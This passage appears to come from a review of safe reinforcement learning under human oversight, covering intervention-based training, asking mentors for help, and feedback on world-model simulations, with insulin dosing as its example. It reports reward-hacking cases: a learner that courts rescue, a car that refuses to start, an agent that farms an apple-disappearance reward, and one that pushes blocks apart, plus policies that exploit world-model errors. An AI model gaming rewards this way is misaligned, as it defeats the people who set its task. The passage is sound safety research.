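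After about 50 minutes of training, with the person driving just over a quarter of the time, HACO completed 83% of test drives on new roads without help. The best ordinary reinforcement learner completed 82%, but it had about 2,768 collisions in training, against HACO's 30. A human supervisor greatly reduces harm but can't rule it out, and 30 collisions in 50 minutes would be intolerable on a real street, even if some were with traffic cones.

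The experiments also revealed two ways in which takeovers can teach the wrong lesson. In one, the researchers removed the penalty for needing help, and the learner drove straight at the edge of the road. Being rescued had become valuable, because a rescue was followed by good driving. In the other, they charged the same penalty for every takeover, and the car refused to leave the starting point. People react late, so a flat penalty can fall on a correct move that the learner makes just as the person grabs the wheel. Li and colleagues fixed this by making the penalty depend on how much the two actions differed:

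$$c=1-\cos\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between the learner's action and the person's, with each action treated as a vector of steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. Both of these variants failed completely, though each was run only once because human time was limited. HACO also drove timidly, since people usually rescue a car by slowing it down.

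In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a related method on a real unmanned ground vehicle and report that it learned to drive in a practical amount of time. However, they warn that continuous supervision is hard to use on a large scale because it is demanding for the operator.

Corrections take less extra work to collect from cars already on the road, because their drivers have to supervise them anyway. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 11,162 takeovers in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai, each covering the 30 seconds before and after the takeover. Some drivers took over too late and others had no need to, so training the car to copy every recording would teach it some of their mistakes, such as reacting late.

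The researchers therefore generated alternatives to each recorded path. Some began the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others were variations on the car's own plans, in case the takeover had been unnecessary. A scoring model, trained on normal driving and on the moments before takeovers, ranked the alternatives. If one scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it replaced that path as the training example. This happened for about a third of the examples from the last six seconds before a takeover.

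Ren and colleagues then tested the results on 587 difficult scenarios reconstructed from other recordings. The original system succeeded in 70.9% of them. Copying the drivers raised this to 75.3%, and using the improved examples raised it to 81.6%. When another vehicle cut in, copying lowered the success rate slightly, from 86.9% to 84.9%, while the improved examples raised it to 92.7%. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the scenarios don't show how real drivers would respond to it. Still, the study is good evidence that developers shouldn't treat a takeover as a perfect demonstration.

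A hospital with permission to train on its doctors' corrections could collect them in the same way.

### A supervisor made from one demonstration

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoSERL, a system that trains a robot arm without a live supervisor on tasks such as plugging in a USB connector, hanging up a spoon and opening a drawer. A person demonstrates the task once, along a path that avoids obstacles, and marks two points on the path: a safe position to return to, and a position where the robot is in firm contact with the object.

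The system then supervises the robot using fixed rules. If the robot strays more than two centimetres from the relevant stretch of the demonstrated path, the system steers it back, but only to a point further along, so that it doesn't undo its progress. If the robot gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the system moves it to the safe position and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes a task with fewer than ten interventions, the system stops intervening. Without this cutoff, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined, partly because the robot came to rely on the corrections.

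AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts on all six tasks. A rival method with a live human supervisor and 20 demonstrations did too, but it took longer on three tasks. On the spoon task, for example, it took 70 minutes and AutoSERL took 35. The two methods took equally long on two tasks, and the human-supervised method was two minutes faster on the USB connector. AutoSERL's robot also did more than copy its demonstration, since it plugged in a connector in 54 steps when the demonstration had taken 99.

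Someone still had to label each attempt as a success or failure by hand. The more important limitation is that a single path describes only one way to succeed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery rule doesn't work well when a task can fail in many different ways. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a more flexible approach, in which a second learner decides when to step in, what to do and when to give back control. A person still remains ready to take over for safety.

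For insulin, the equivalent of AutoSERL would take the doses a good doctor charted for one patient and pull every other patient's doses back towards them. Two patients can need very different amounts, so this would sometimes move a patient from a safe dose to a harmful one.

### Doses that do harm later

A doctor supervising hourly doses has much more time to intervene than a driver does. She has several minutes to read the chart and change the dose before the patient receives it. How much this helps depends on how soon the harm becomes visible.

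She can catch the forty-unit dose easily. It is locally avoidable, and a programmer could probably catch it too, with a fixed maximum.

Several moderate doses in a row are harder to stop in time. Each may look reasonable for the current reading, but their effects can overlap and push the patient's blood sugar dangerously low two hours later. The doctor has to block the second or third dose while the reading is still normal. If she only notices the problem at four o'clock, she can give glucose, but the learner may then connect the correction with the four o'clock dose instead of the one at two o'clock. Ren and colleagues dealt with late corrections by shifting them earlier by up to two and a half seconds. For insulin, somebody would have to work out how many hours to shift them, and a different dose at two o'clock would have changed every later reading. A world model could help if it predicted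 blood sugar accurately enough.

Intervention works worst for harm that takes days to appear. Suppose an insulin-dosing policy keeps patients' blood sugar slightly too high, and a few more of them develop infections later in the week. No single dose is catastrophic, so the doctor has no particular dose to block. She may never find out that the doses contributed, since some patients get infections under any policy. Comparing outcomes across many patients could reveal the pattern, but only after those patients had received the doses.

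The doctor's approvals would also mislead an automated supervisor. Every dose she lets through enters the Blocker's training data as safe, so the Blocker would approve the same kinds of harmful dose for every later patient. The Road Runner researchers could find their labelling mistakes in 20 minutes by looking at the frames again, but a doctor who looked at the same charts again would probably make the same decisions. She would also have to keep supervising after the Blocker was ready if the trial needed qualified oversight under Article 60.

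The doctor may stay on duty without paying attention, as the Uber crash showed, and even when she is paying attention she may defer to the machine. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people relied too heavily on advice simply because it was labelled as coming from an AI, even when it contradicted their own correct judgement. A doctor who has approved hundreds of sensible doses has better reason to trust the learner than those people had to trust the label, which makes it easier for her to approve a bad dose. The paper also describes a system that alerts people when they seem to trust a machine too much. To do that for insulin, the system would need data on how often the learner is wrong about patients like this one. For harms that appear slowly, the hospital wouldn't have that data until long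 after she had approved the dose.

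## Asking an expert only in unfamiliar situations

A doctor who checks every dose a learner proposes spends most of her time approving good ones. She could do other work if the learner asked her only when it needed help, and did so less often as it learned. This is easy to arrange in most tasks, because a learner that asks too rarely makes a mistake and learns from it, but on a hospital ward that mistake may kill someone. Can a learner that must never cause a catastrophe still need the doctor less over time?

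*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes mathematically whether an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes while only rarely asking a teacher for help. It shows that no algorithm can reliably do this in general, but that it is possible if the teacher follows a rule simple enough to learn.

### Multiplying the chances

At each step, the learner sees a situation $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks a mentor, who is the expert on call. Every action has some chance $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The learner's aim is to maximize the product

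$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

which is its chance of getting through all *T* steps without a catastrophe.

Small risks compound over many steps. A learner that is 99.9% safe at every step has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely, because $0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$. With hourly insulin doses, 1,000 steps cover the first day after surgery for about 42 patients. To have a 99% chance of completing those steps safely, each dose would have to be 99.999% safe.

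Most learning theory requires only a low average error. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an average error of 0.1%, and it passes the usual test as long as that average keeps falling in longer runs, even if every mistake is fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total risk to vanish, not just the average.

The learner never finds out how safe its actions were, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It gets no feedback on outcomes, only the mentor's answer, which is the action she would take in the current situation. The learner's shortfall, or regret, is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The researchers want both the shortfall and the share of steps spent asking to tend to zero as *T* grows.

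None of this could work unless an answer about one patient carried over to similar patients. Write $\pi^m(x)$ for the mentor's action in situation *x*. The assumption, which the paper calls local generalization, is that for some constant *L*

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The left side is the change in safety when the learner treats patient *x* with the answer the mentor gave for patient *x′*. The right side is *L* times the distance between the two patients. If *L* is 0.1 and the patients are 0.01 apart, using that answer lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

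### Why a learner that rarely asks can fail

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner whose asking rate tends to zero has a shortfall that tends to 1 on at least one task. On that task, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe, although the mentor never does.

Suppose all possible situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the line is cut into many short sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions carries no risk and which carries a small one, so the expert's answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. A learner that can ask far fewer questions than there are sections has to guess in most of them, and about half of its guesses are wrong.

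Under local generalization, the risk of the wrong action must rise gradually from zero at a section's edge, so it can only be tiny in a narrow section. If there were as many sections as steps, a learner that always guessed wrong would still have a fair chance of survival. The proof therefore uses fewer sections than steps but more sections than questions.

For example, with a million steps, 1,000 questions, 30,000 sections and an *L* of 1, the learner has no answer for at least 29,000 sections, so it picks the wrong action about 483,000 times. Each wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 120,000, so the expected number of catastrophes is about 4. The chance of avoiding them all is $e^{-4}$, or about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

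### When the mentor's rule is learnable

That task needs a mentor whose choices flip thousands of times along the line without any pattern, and few experts behave that way. Plaut and colleagues next assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "give insulin if the reading is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because the threshold can be set to give or withhold insulin at any single reading, but no threshold gives insulin at 150 and withholds it at 200.

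If the class has only a finite VC dimension, the situations must also be reasonably spread out, so that an opponent can't concentrate them on the few points where the learner is unsure. If an opponent can choose the situations freely, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the opponent can force.

Under either condition, the researchers give an algorithm whose shortfall and asking rate both tend to zero. It has two safeguards. A standard method called Hedge gives every candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random moments, and cuts the weight of the candidates that disagree with her. This limits the number of mistakes. The learner also asks whenever it is about to act in a situation too far from the ones it has asked about, which limits the cost of each mistake. If *M* is the number of times its chosen policy differs from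 the mentor's and *r* is the largest distance it tolerates, then

$$\text{shortfall}\le M\times L\times r$$

The learner needs both the distance check and Hedge. One mistake could be fatal without the distance check. Without Hedge, the learner might lose 0.001 of safety at every step, which over 1,000 steps would bring its safety back to 37%. In a longer run *M* grows, but the algorithm shrinks *r* faster, so their product still tends to zero.

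The learner sets *r* according to the planned length of the run, so the result means that a developer who plans a longer run can choose settings with a lower total risk. A given learner doesn't become safer the longer it runs, because its total risk can only accumulate.

Besides local generalization and a learnable class, the guarantee assumes a mentor who is always available, answers before the learner acts, and follows one fixed policy. It also assumes that the learner can accurately measure how far a new situation is from earlier ones, though the learner doesn't need to know *L*.

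Local generalization is the most important assumption. Plaut and colleagues show what happens without it by imagining a mentor who acts differently in one narrow band of situations, where copying her usual answer is fatal. Although her rule is very simple, a learner that rarely asks will probably never ask inside the band, and it will eventually have to act there.

### Consequences that can't be undone

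The 2024 model compares the learner and the mentor on the same series of situations. If the learner gives a bad dose that puts a patient into shock, the model compares its later actions with what the mentor would do for a patient in shock. A learner could therefore ruin the patient's chances of recovery and still score well for its care afterwards.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares how well the learner does with how well a mentor would have done if in charge from the start. The learner has to earn a high reward as well as avoid catastrophe, and nobody resets the world after a failure. In an example that illustrates the difficulty, one action leads to a high reward forever and another to a low reward forever. A learner on its own can't tell which is which without trying one, but a mentor can show it the right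 one.

Suppose a hospital applied their rule to insulin. The learner reads the chart and provisionally chooses four units by a weighted vote of its candidate policies. It then searches the charts it has already called the doctor about for those where she chose four units. If one of them is close enough to the new chart, the learner gives four units. Otherwise it calls her, gives the dose she chooses, and stores the chart with her answer. So if she chose two units for all the patients who resemble this one, the learner calls her, however ordinary the patient looks.

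The agent also occasionally asks the doctor about familiar patients, chosen at random, to correct the weights of its candidates. Under the formal rule, it then gives its own dose even if the doctor has just named a different one, which no hospital would accept.

Plaut and colleagues prove that under this rule, both the asking rate and the learner's average shortfall in reward per step tend to zero. They split the shortfall into a part due to worse actions and a part due to ending up in worse situations than the mentor would have. The second part is harder to bound, but the learner never uses the safety values $\mu_t$, so its guarantee holds for every possible set of them at once. The proof can therefore treat arrival in any chosen group of situations as the catastrophe, which limits how far the learner's path can drift from the mentor's.

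### How slowly the questions decline

Under these assumptions, the answer to the opening question is therefore yes, but the asking rate can decline extremely slowly. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the 2025 bound on that rate shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table omits the bound's constants, so it gives only a sense of scale.

| Numbers describing a situation | Asking rate in a run of a million steps | How much longer a run must be to halve the rate |
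|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 3 | 18% | 256 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4 million times |
| 70 | 91% | about 6 × 10⁴² times |

The last row is there because GLUCOSE uses more than 70 measurements. After a million hourly doses, enough to cover the first day for about 42,000 patients, the doctor might still be choosing most of the doses, because a space with many dimensions has too many corners for the learner to have asked about a situation near each one.

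These are upper limits, and a real learner might ask far fewer questions. Many measurements on a chart rise and fall together, so patients probably differ in far fewer than 70 independent ways. Plaut and colleagues also point out that their learner starts from nothing, and that existing records could greatly reduce the number of questions. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it takes too much computation.

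*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a learner that hands over to a mentor when its own forecast turns bad, without measuring distance. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out treating a huge negative reward as possible. After it has consistently received good rewards, it expects little gain and a possible disaster from anything new. It also hands over at random, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as the best of several mentors at nearly every step, and that, when acting on its own, it is never the first to cause any kind of event that can be described simply. The mentor only has to know one safe action, whereas the person supervising Saunders and colleagues' Atari learners had to recognize every dangerous one. However, the learner forecasts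 with an idealized method that no computer can carry out exactly.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) replaces the mentor with the option to abstain, which always has a safe, known result. But if every situation is far from what the learner knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would help. Abstaining is also less useful in medicine, because giving no insulin to a patient with high blood sugar has its own risks.

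### Experiments with selective questions

In simulations, learners do better when they can ask for help, but the evidence that they ask at the right times is much weaker.

In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. Their method, SPARQ, requests the right action when the robot's results get worse or stop improving for a set number of steps. After each request, it waits a while before it can make another, and it stops when its budget of requests runs out. They compared SPARQ with never requesting help, always requesting it and requesting it at random, over 50,000 training steps.

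| When the robot asks | Success rate | Budget used | Questions per success | Return after the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 0 | 91.1 |
| Always | 100% | 26.6% | 1.33 | 198.4 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 0.63 | 196.6 |
| When progress stalls (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% | 0.66 | 192.4 |

SPARQ and asking at random both halved the number of questions without losing any successes, though asking at random used slightly fewer questions and achieved a slightly higher return. Muraleedharan and Anamika attribute this to the simplicity of the task, in which the robot only needs to know the cube's position on a table, so help is useful at almost any moment. They report that SPARQ spread its questions more evenly, which would be easier on a human helper. They tested only one simulated task and leave repeated runs with different random seeds to future work.

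SPARQ would also be the wrong design for a constrained task, even if it had clearly performed best, because it queries the expert after results have got worse. If the learner doses patients, those worse results are the harm that the query was meant to prevent.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a learner closer to the one in the theory, which asks an expert for help when it is unsure or when the scene looks unusual. The test used CoinRun, a video game where a character must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the learner learned to run right and ignore the coin. In the test version, the coin could be anywhere. The expert was a second program trained on that version.

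The expert's help improved the results in every version. But the learners that asked when they were unsure of their next move mostly ran past the coin and asked only after reaching the right-hand wall. Learners that asked at random did clearly better, and about as well as those that used the best detector of unusual scenes.

The researchers then trained two helpers directly on the test version, to see how well any helper could choose when to ask. Both did far better than every other method. One received the game's images and asked in 11.4% of the moments when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the learner's internal summary of the scene and asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the summary probably didn't contain the coin, because during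 training the learner could score well without detecting it.

Any rule based on familiarity has a serious problem. The learner compares situations using its own descriptions of them, which may omit the detail that makes a new situation dangerous.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested whether the difficulty was specific to one game by comparing 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back, across 19 simulated environments. The learners had to choose a method without having worked with the expert. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of what was possible. Danesh and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the simple kinds of rule the methods search through, so better rules may close some of the gap.

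### Patients who look alike

Plaut and colleagues defend local generalization with a medical example. A 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray and a 3.1-millimetre spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should apply to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a description that recorded only size would mislead the learner, but a better description would represent the two spots as very different.

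The reply works only if the record contains the relevant difference between patients. Suppose two patients have identical charts after heart surgery, but the second has eaten very little for weeks and nobody wrote it down. The usual dose may be safe for the first patient but send the second's blood sugar dangerously low. The distance between the charts is zero, so *L* times the distance is zero for any *L*, and the inequality fails. Redesigning the description can't help, because identical charts would still produce identical descriptions.

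The learner won't ask about the second patient, because she looks familiar. If one patient in 1,000 has a hidden condition that makes the usual dose catastrophic, the chance of treating 1,000 patients without a catastrophe is again 37%. Asking about more similar charts wouldn't change that unless one belonged to a patient with the condition. A doctor who checked every dose at the bedside might notice how thin the patient was. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner fully observes the situation. They call this assumption limiting, and it is plainly false for hospital patients.

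The mentor can also be wrong. Suppose she works from the same chart in another building and would have chosen the same dose. If the patient is harmed, the learner's shortfall is still zero, because the guarantee is only that it will do nearly as well as she would. If she is 99.9% safe at each step, a learner that matches her perfectly has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps safely. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid uses where no such mentor exists.

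That advice doesn't fit a hospital very well, because patients need insulin whether or not their doctors are almost always safe. A learner that matched the doctors while taking up less of their time would have some value. But the learner, like Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, can repeat a doctor's mistake with every similar patient. It ignores outcomes, so its rule doesn't make it ask again when those patients do badly.

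A ward also has several doctors, and if they disagree on principle, the learner has no single fixed policy to approach. It might store one doctor's dose of four units in the morning and another doctor's dose of two units for a nearly identical chart at night. Both doses would then count as familiar, and the learner could give either without calling anyone.

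## Judging simulated behaviour instead of real behaviour

A learner that asks a doctor for help can ask only about the patients it meets. If none of them comes close to dangerously low blood sugar, the doctor never teaches it what to do in that situation, and if one does, it learns while a patient is at risk. But people can also judge actions that nobody has taken. For example, a doctor can reject a forty-unit dose of insulin for an imaginary patient without involving a real one.

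Feedback on simulated behaviour removes the need for permission to act in the real world while the learner trains. If the simulated patients are based on real charts, the developer still needs permission to keep those records and train on them. Simulation doesn't help with sexual abuse imagery that British law forbids anyone to make, because generating an example is itself a crime.

### Simulators, world models and written cases

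In a hand-built simulator, a programmer writes the rules that determine what happens after each action. The robots in Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments moved in this kind of simulator. These simulators work well for objects that follow known physics, but not for a patient's response to insulin.

A computer can instead learn a world model from records, as in Xu and colleagues' obstacle tasks. The model predicts the next situation from the current one and an action, and repeating this step can produce an imaginary course of events. This method needs records rather than handwritten rules, but mistakes are harder to find because there are no written rules to inspect.

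With a written case, the expert reads a description of a situation and judges a response to it, as the psychiatrists did when they rated replies to invented users. This needs no simulator, but the expert has to work out the consequences in her head.

An expert reading a written case both forecasts the effect of a dose and judges whether that effect is acceptable. A simulator makes the forecast for her, so she judges only the result it shows. If the simulator's forecast is wrong, her judgement may be sound but apply to something that would never happen.

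### How ReQueST works

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that combines a world model with human judgements. ReQueST first trains the world model on recorded behaviour. The researchers mostly recorded random actions, though they suggest that safe expert demonstrations and examples of past failures could be used instead.

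The system then composes imaginary behaviour to ask the user about. Random examples would mostly be uninformative, so it searches for the stretch of behaviour τ that maximizes

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

where $J(\tau)$ measures how informative a judgement of τ would be, $p(\tau)$ is how likely τ is according to the world model, and λ sets the balance between informative and realistic questions.

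ReQueST uses four versions of *J* in turn:

- One looks for behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagree.
- Another looks for behaviour with the highest predicted reward, in case the reward model overrates it. A dosing system might give its top score to a plan that holds blood sugar barely above 70, and a doctor who saw that plan could mark it unsafe before any patient received it.
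- A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of danger.
- The last looks for behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled.

Reddy and colleagues use the trolley problem to illustrate the value of searching. A train is heading towards some people, and the conductor can divert it onto another track. If the other track is empty, a conductor who wants to minimise deaths and one who refuses to harm anyone by her own act will both divert the train. If the other track holds more people, neither will. They act differently only when the other track holds fewer people but isn't empty. That case is rare, so a learner that waited for it might never learn which principle its teacher holds. A dosing system could similarly generate two insulin plans, one with a higher risk of dangerously low blood sugar and the other with a higher risk of infection, and present them to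 each doctor to choose between.

The user labels every step of the imaginary behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model learns to predict the labels. Each label has a fixed reward. In one task the rewards were 1, 0 and −10, so a step with a predicted 80% chance of being neutral and 20% chance of being unsafe is worth −2. The system then uses the improved reward model to compose new questions, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

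Finally, the agent acts by planning, using a method called model predictive control. It uses the world model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, scores them with the reward model, carries out the first part of the highest-scoring sequence, and then plans again.

### A trap the learner never visited

One experiment tested whether judging simulated behaviour could teach a learner about a danger it had never encountered. A point had to move across a square to a goal in the lower left while avoiding a trap in the upper right. During training, it started in the lower left corner, where it had little reason to go near the trap. In the test, it started in the opposite corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal.

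Agents trained with feedback only on their real behaviour never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe position correctly, and its agent never entered the trap, although it had visited no unsafe positions in training.

The conditions were very favourable. The "user" was a program with access to the trap's location, and the researchers wrote the rules of motion instead of learning them from records. Each question also showed the point jumping straight from its starting corner to another position, which its speed limit made impossible. The experiment is good evidence that labels on imaginary danger can teach a learner to avoid real danger, but it did not test whether a world model trained on records would put the trap in the right place.

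Reddy and colleagues did learn a world model for a second task, a car-racing video game seen from above. ReQueST again beat methods that used feedback on real behaviour. The most realistic questions worked best here, and the researchers point out that the car met similar situations in training and in the test. They add that people can find unrealistic images hard to label, but this experiment couldn't test that because its user was also a program.

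### Apples beside a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022), Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the test with human teachers and a more realistic world. The agent had a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena and had to collect three apples, one behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

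Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena, with instructions to go everywhere, try everything and not fall off. The world model trained on these 160 person-hours of play. Contractors then spent another ten hours judging short clips generated by the world model. For each clip they drew a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, giving the lowest possible score whenever the agent came close to the edge.

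The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learner collected all three, but fell off more than 900 times in training even in the best case. An agent that moved at random collected one apple and fell in about half of its attempts. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training than the standard learner, all of them contractors' mistakes during exploration. These figures imply that the contractors, who had been told not to fall, did so at least 45 times in each version of the arena.

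In another version, the agent received its reward through the distance between two movable blocks. The standard learner ignored the apples and pushed the blocks apart, which set its reward permanently high. Only ReQueST learned the task, because its reward came from the contractors' judgements. It still bumped into the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas.

The judging was cheap, since ten hours of a physician's time would cost $1,800 at $180 an hour, and performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 clips. Most of the work went into the records. For insulin, 160 hours of free exploration on patients would be unacceptable at any price, so the world model would have to be learned from existing charts.

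Rahtz and colleagues report several problems. Apples flickered in and out of the world model's predictions, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The researchers had also written a rule that rewarded the agent when an apple suddenly disappeared at close range, as it does when the agent eats it. The agent learned to walk up to an apple, turn sharply away and look back, which earned the reward repeatedly without eating anything. Planning was also slow, taking about 15 minutes on 50 machines for 15 seconds of play. That is too slow for driving a car but would be fast enough for setting hourly insulin doses.

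### Playing inside the learned simulator

ReQueST's search for informative questions is also slow. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) ran it on the car-racing game, and each clip took more than three minutes to generate. The best-performing version needed 75 clips, which meant the user had to wait about four hours.

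Their own method, DROPJ, lets the user create the examples. The researchers first trained a world model on 600 recorded drives, which were mostly safe but included some deliberate mistakes. The user then drove inside the world model with the arrow keys, watching its predicted images on a screen. Ten drives of 30 seconds were enough, and the user was supposed to leave the road now and then, since simulated driving couldn't hurt anyone. On one measure of variety, the clips from these drives scored 25.6, compared with 14.4 for ReQueST's.

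The user then saw pairs of short clips from the drives and said whether each clip was safe. The user had to say which clip was better only if they judged both safe. Each answer became a target for the reward model's predicted chance that the first clip is preferable. The last column of the table shows the gap between the two clips' total rewards that would match the target under the Bradley–Terry formula.

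| The user's answers | Target | Matching gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| First clip safe, second unsafe | 1 | As large as possible |
| Both safe, first better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Both safe, equally good | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |

A safety reason therefore counts for more than a preference for faster driving. Kazantzidis and colleagues state as a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritise safety, but their proof shows only that training gives more weight to fitting the safety answers. It does not guarantee anything about how the car will drive.

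As the table shows, when the user marks both clips unsafe, the reward model receives the same target as for two equally good clips. A doctor judging two dangerous insulin plans could say that both are dangerous, but this version of DROPJ would discard that information. It learns what is dangerous only from pairs in which one clip is safe and the other is unsafe.

### Results and trade-offs

DROPJ trained without any unsafe driving beyond the mistakes in the original records. A standard learner with access to the game's true score drove on the grass for roughly 50,000 steps before it mastered the track.

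After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes to answer, the DROPJ car left the road significantly less often than cars trained on plain comparisons. The safety questions added less than a second per pair. But the car scored lower than the one trained on comparisons that allowed ties, because it slowed for bends. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend DROPJ for city centres and plain comparisons for races.

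These results are based on feedback from very few people. The paper refers to "real-user experiments" but gives no number of participants, and it mentions only two people who gave feedback, an original labeller and a second one who repeated part of the work. Each trained car drove ten test tracks, so the statistical tests show that the cars differed from one another, but not that other teachers would produce similar cars.

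The two labellers agreed well. When at least one clip was unsafe and both labellers gave an answer, they contradicted each other 2% of the time, compared with 23% when both clips were safe. The car trained on the second labeller's answers never touched the grass. Agreement matters most for unsafe clips. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the answers, DROPJ still worked with errors in 60% of the comparisons between safe clips, but it failed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. Anyone can see whether a car is on the grass, but experts who disagreed about safety as much as the three psychiatrists did might well exceed that 15% limit.

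A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the user named the most serious problem in each pair. The researchers could trade one danger for another by changing the weight of each reason. With slightly less weight on potholes, the car almost never left the road but hit more potholes. Slightly less weight on grass had the opposite effect. Dangers that affect each other were harder to balance. Lowering the weight on collisions also made the learner's car hit more potholes, because other cars knocked it into them.

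In the version with both potholes and cars, giving safety reasons more weight than ordinary preferences no longer had a clear benefit. The car had fewer collisions but spent more time on the grass and in potholes. The dangers are linked at least as closely on a hospital ward, where treating high blood sugar raises the risk of low blood sugar.

### A world model that is wrong where danger begins

Records of safe behaviour contain few examples of the situations that a learner most needs to avoid, so a world model trained on them may be wrong about those situations. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) describes how, when the records cover an action poorly, the world model can predict outcomes that would not occur, and a policy trained inside it can exploit these errors and seem safer than it is.

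If the simulation showed a patient unharmed by forty units of insulin, a doctor would know that a real patient would be harmed. But if it wrongly showed blood sugar levelling off at a safe 100 after eight units for a patient who had eaten little, she would have no reason to object and would mark the plan as good. The planner then uses the same world model to choose doses. Because it picks the highest-scoring plan, it tends to favour plans whose risks the model underestimates.

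Feedback may also be least informative about the most dangerous situations, if the world model breaks down mainly in those situations. Rahtz and colleagues told their contractors to give a neutral score to any passage too distorted to follow. In the DROPJ study, both labellers skipped 172 of 600 pairs, partly because the images made no sense.

One reply is that the learner doesn't need to know what happens after a fall if it stays away from the edge. Rahtz and colleagues tested this by removing every recorded attempt that contained an unsafe event, then training a new world model, collecting new judgements and training new reward models. The resulting agents were about as safe as before. This is the best evidence against the objection, but the cliff in their arena was visible from a distance. They acknowledge that some dangers give no such warning, such as a robot holding a porcelain cup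 over a stone floor, which is safe until the gripper opens. Insulin dosing is somewhere in between, because falling blood sugar gives warning of a low only if somebody measures it in time.

Developers can also put some failures into the records. Kazantzidis and colleagues recommend including past accidents and controlled ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into foam barriers. Their own records included unsafe drives, but they didn't test DROPJ without them. When they used 25 drives instead of 600, the world model could barely reproduce a bend, but the car still mostly stayed on the road. With 10, the car could hardly drive. Hospital charts already contain dangerous lows that happened by mistake, but a hospital can't cause mild ones on purpose to add to the records.

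A third approach is to detect when the world model's predictions are uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) trains several predictors, measures how much they disagree, and treats a prediction as unsafe when the disagreement passes a threshold. It reports that this worked on camera-based control tasks with limited records. It also notes that predictions can be wrong even in situations similar to the training data, where the predictors may all make the same mistake.

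*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each prediction with what the system then observes, and making the system more cautious when the two differ. A system that doses insulin could check its predicted blood sugar against the next hour's reading. A prediction about infections would take days to check, and the patient would have received many more doses by then.

Safety filters can also be too cautious. A world model usually compresses each situation into a short list of numbers, and a safe situation and an unsafe one can end up with the same list. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safety filter can then refuse the unsafe one only by refusing both. A robot can usually stop and wait when this happens, but a patient with high blood sugar still needs some insulin. Gaps in medical records also make it common for safe and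 unsafe situations to look the same.

Sometimes the world model should not be used for this purpose. *Dream to Remember* (2026), a study of robot control, did not train a reward model inside one of its world models because that world model was judged too inaccurate for improving a policy.

### Simulating people

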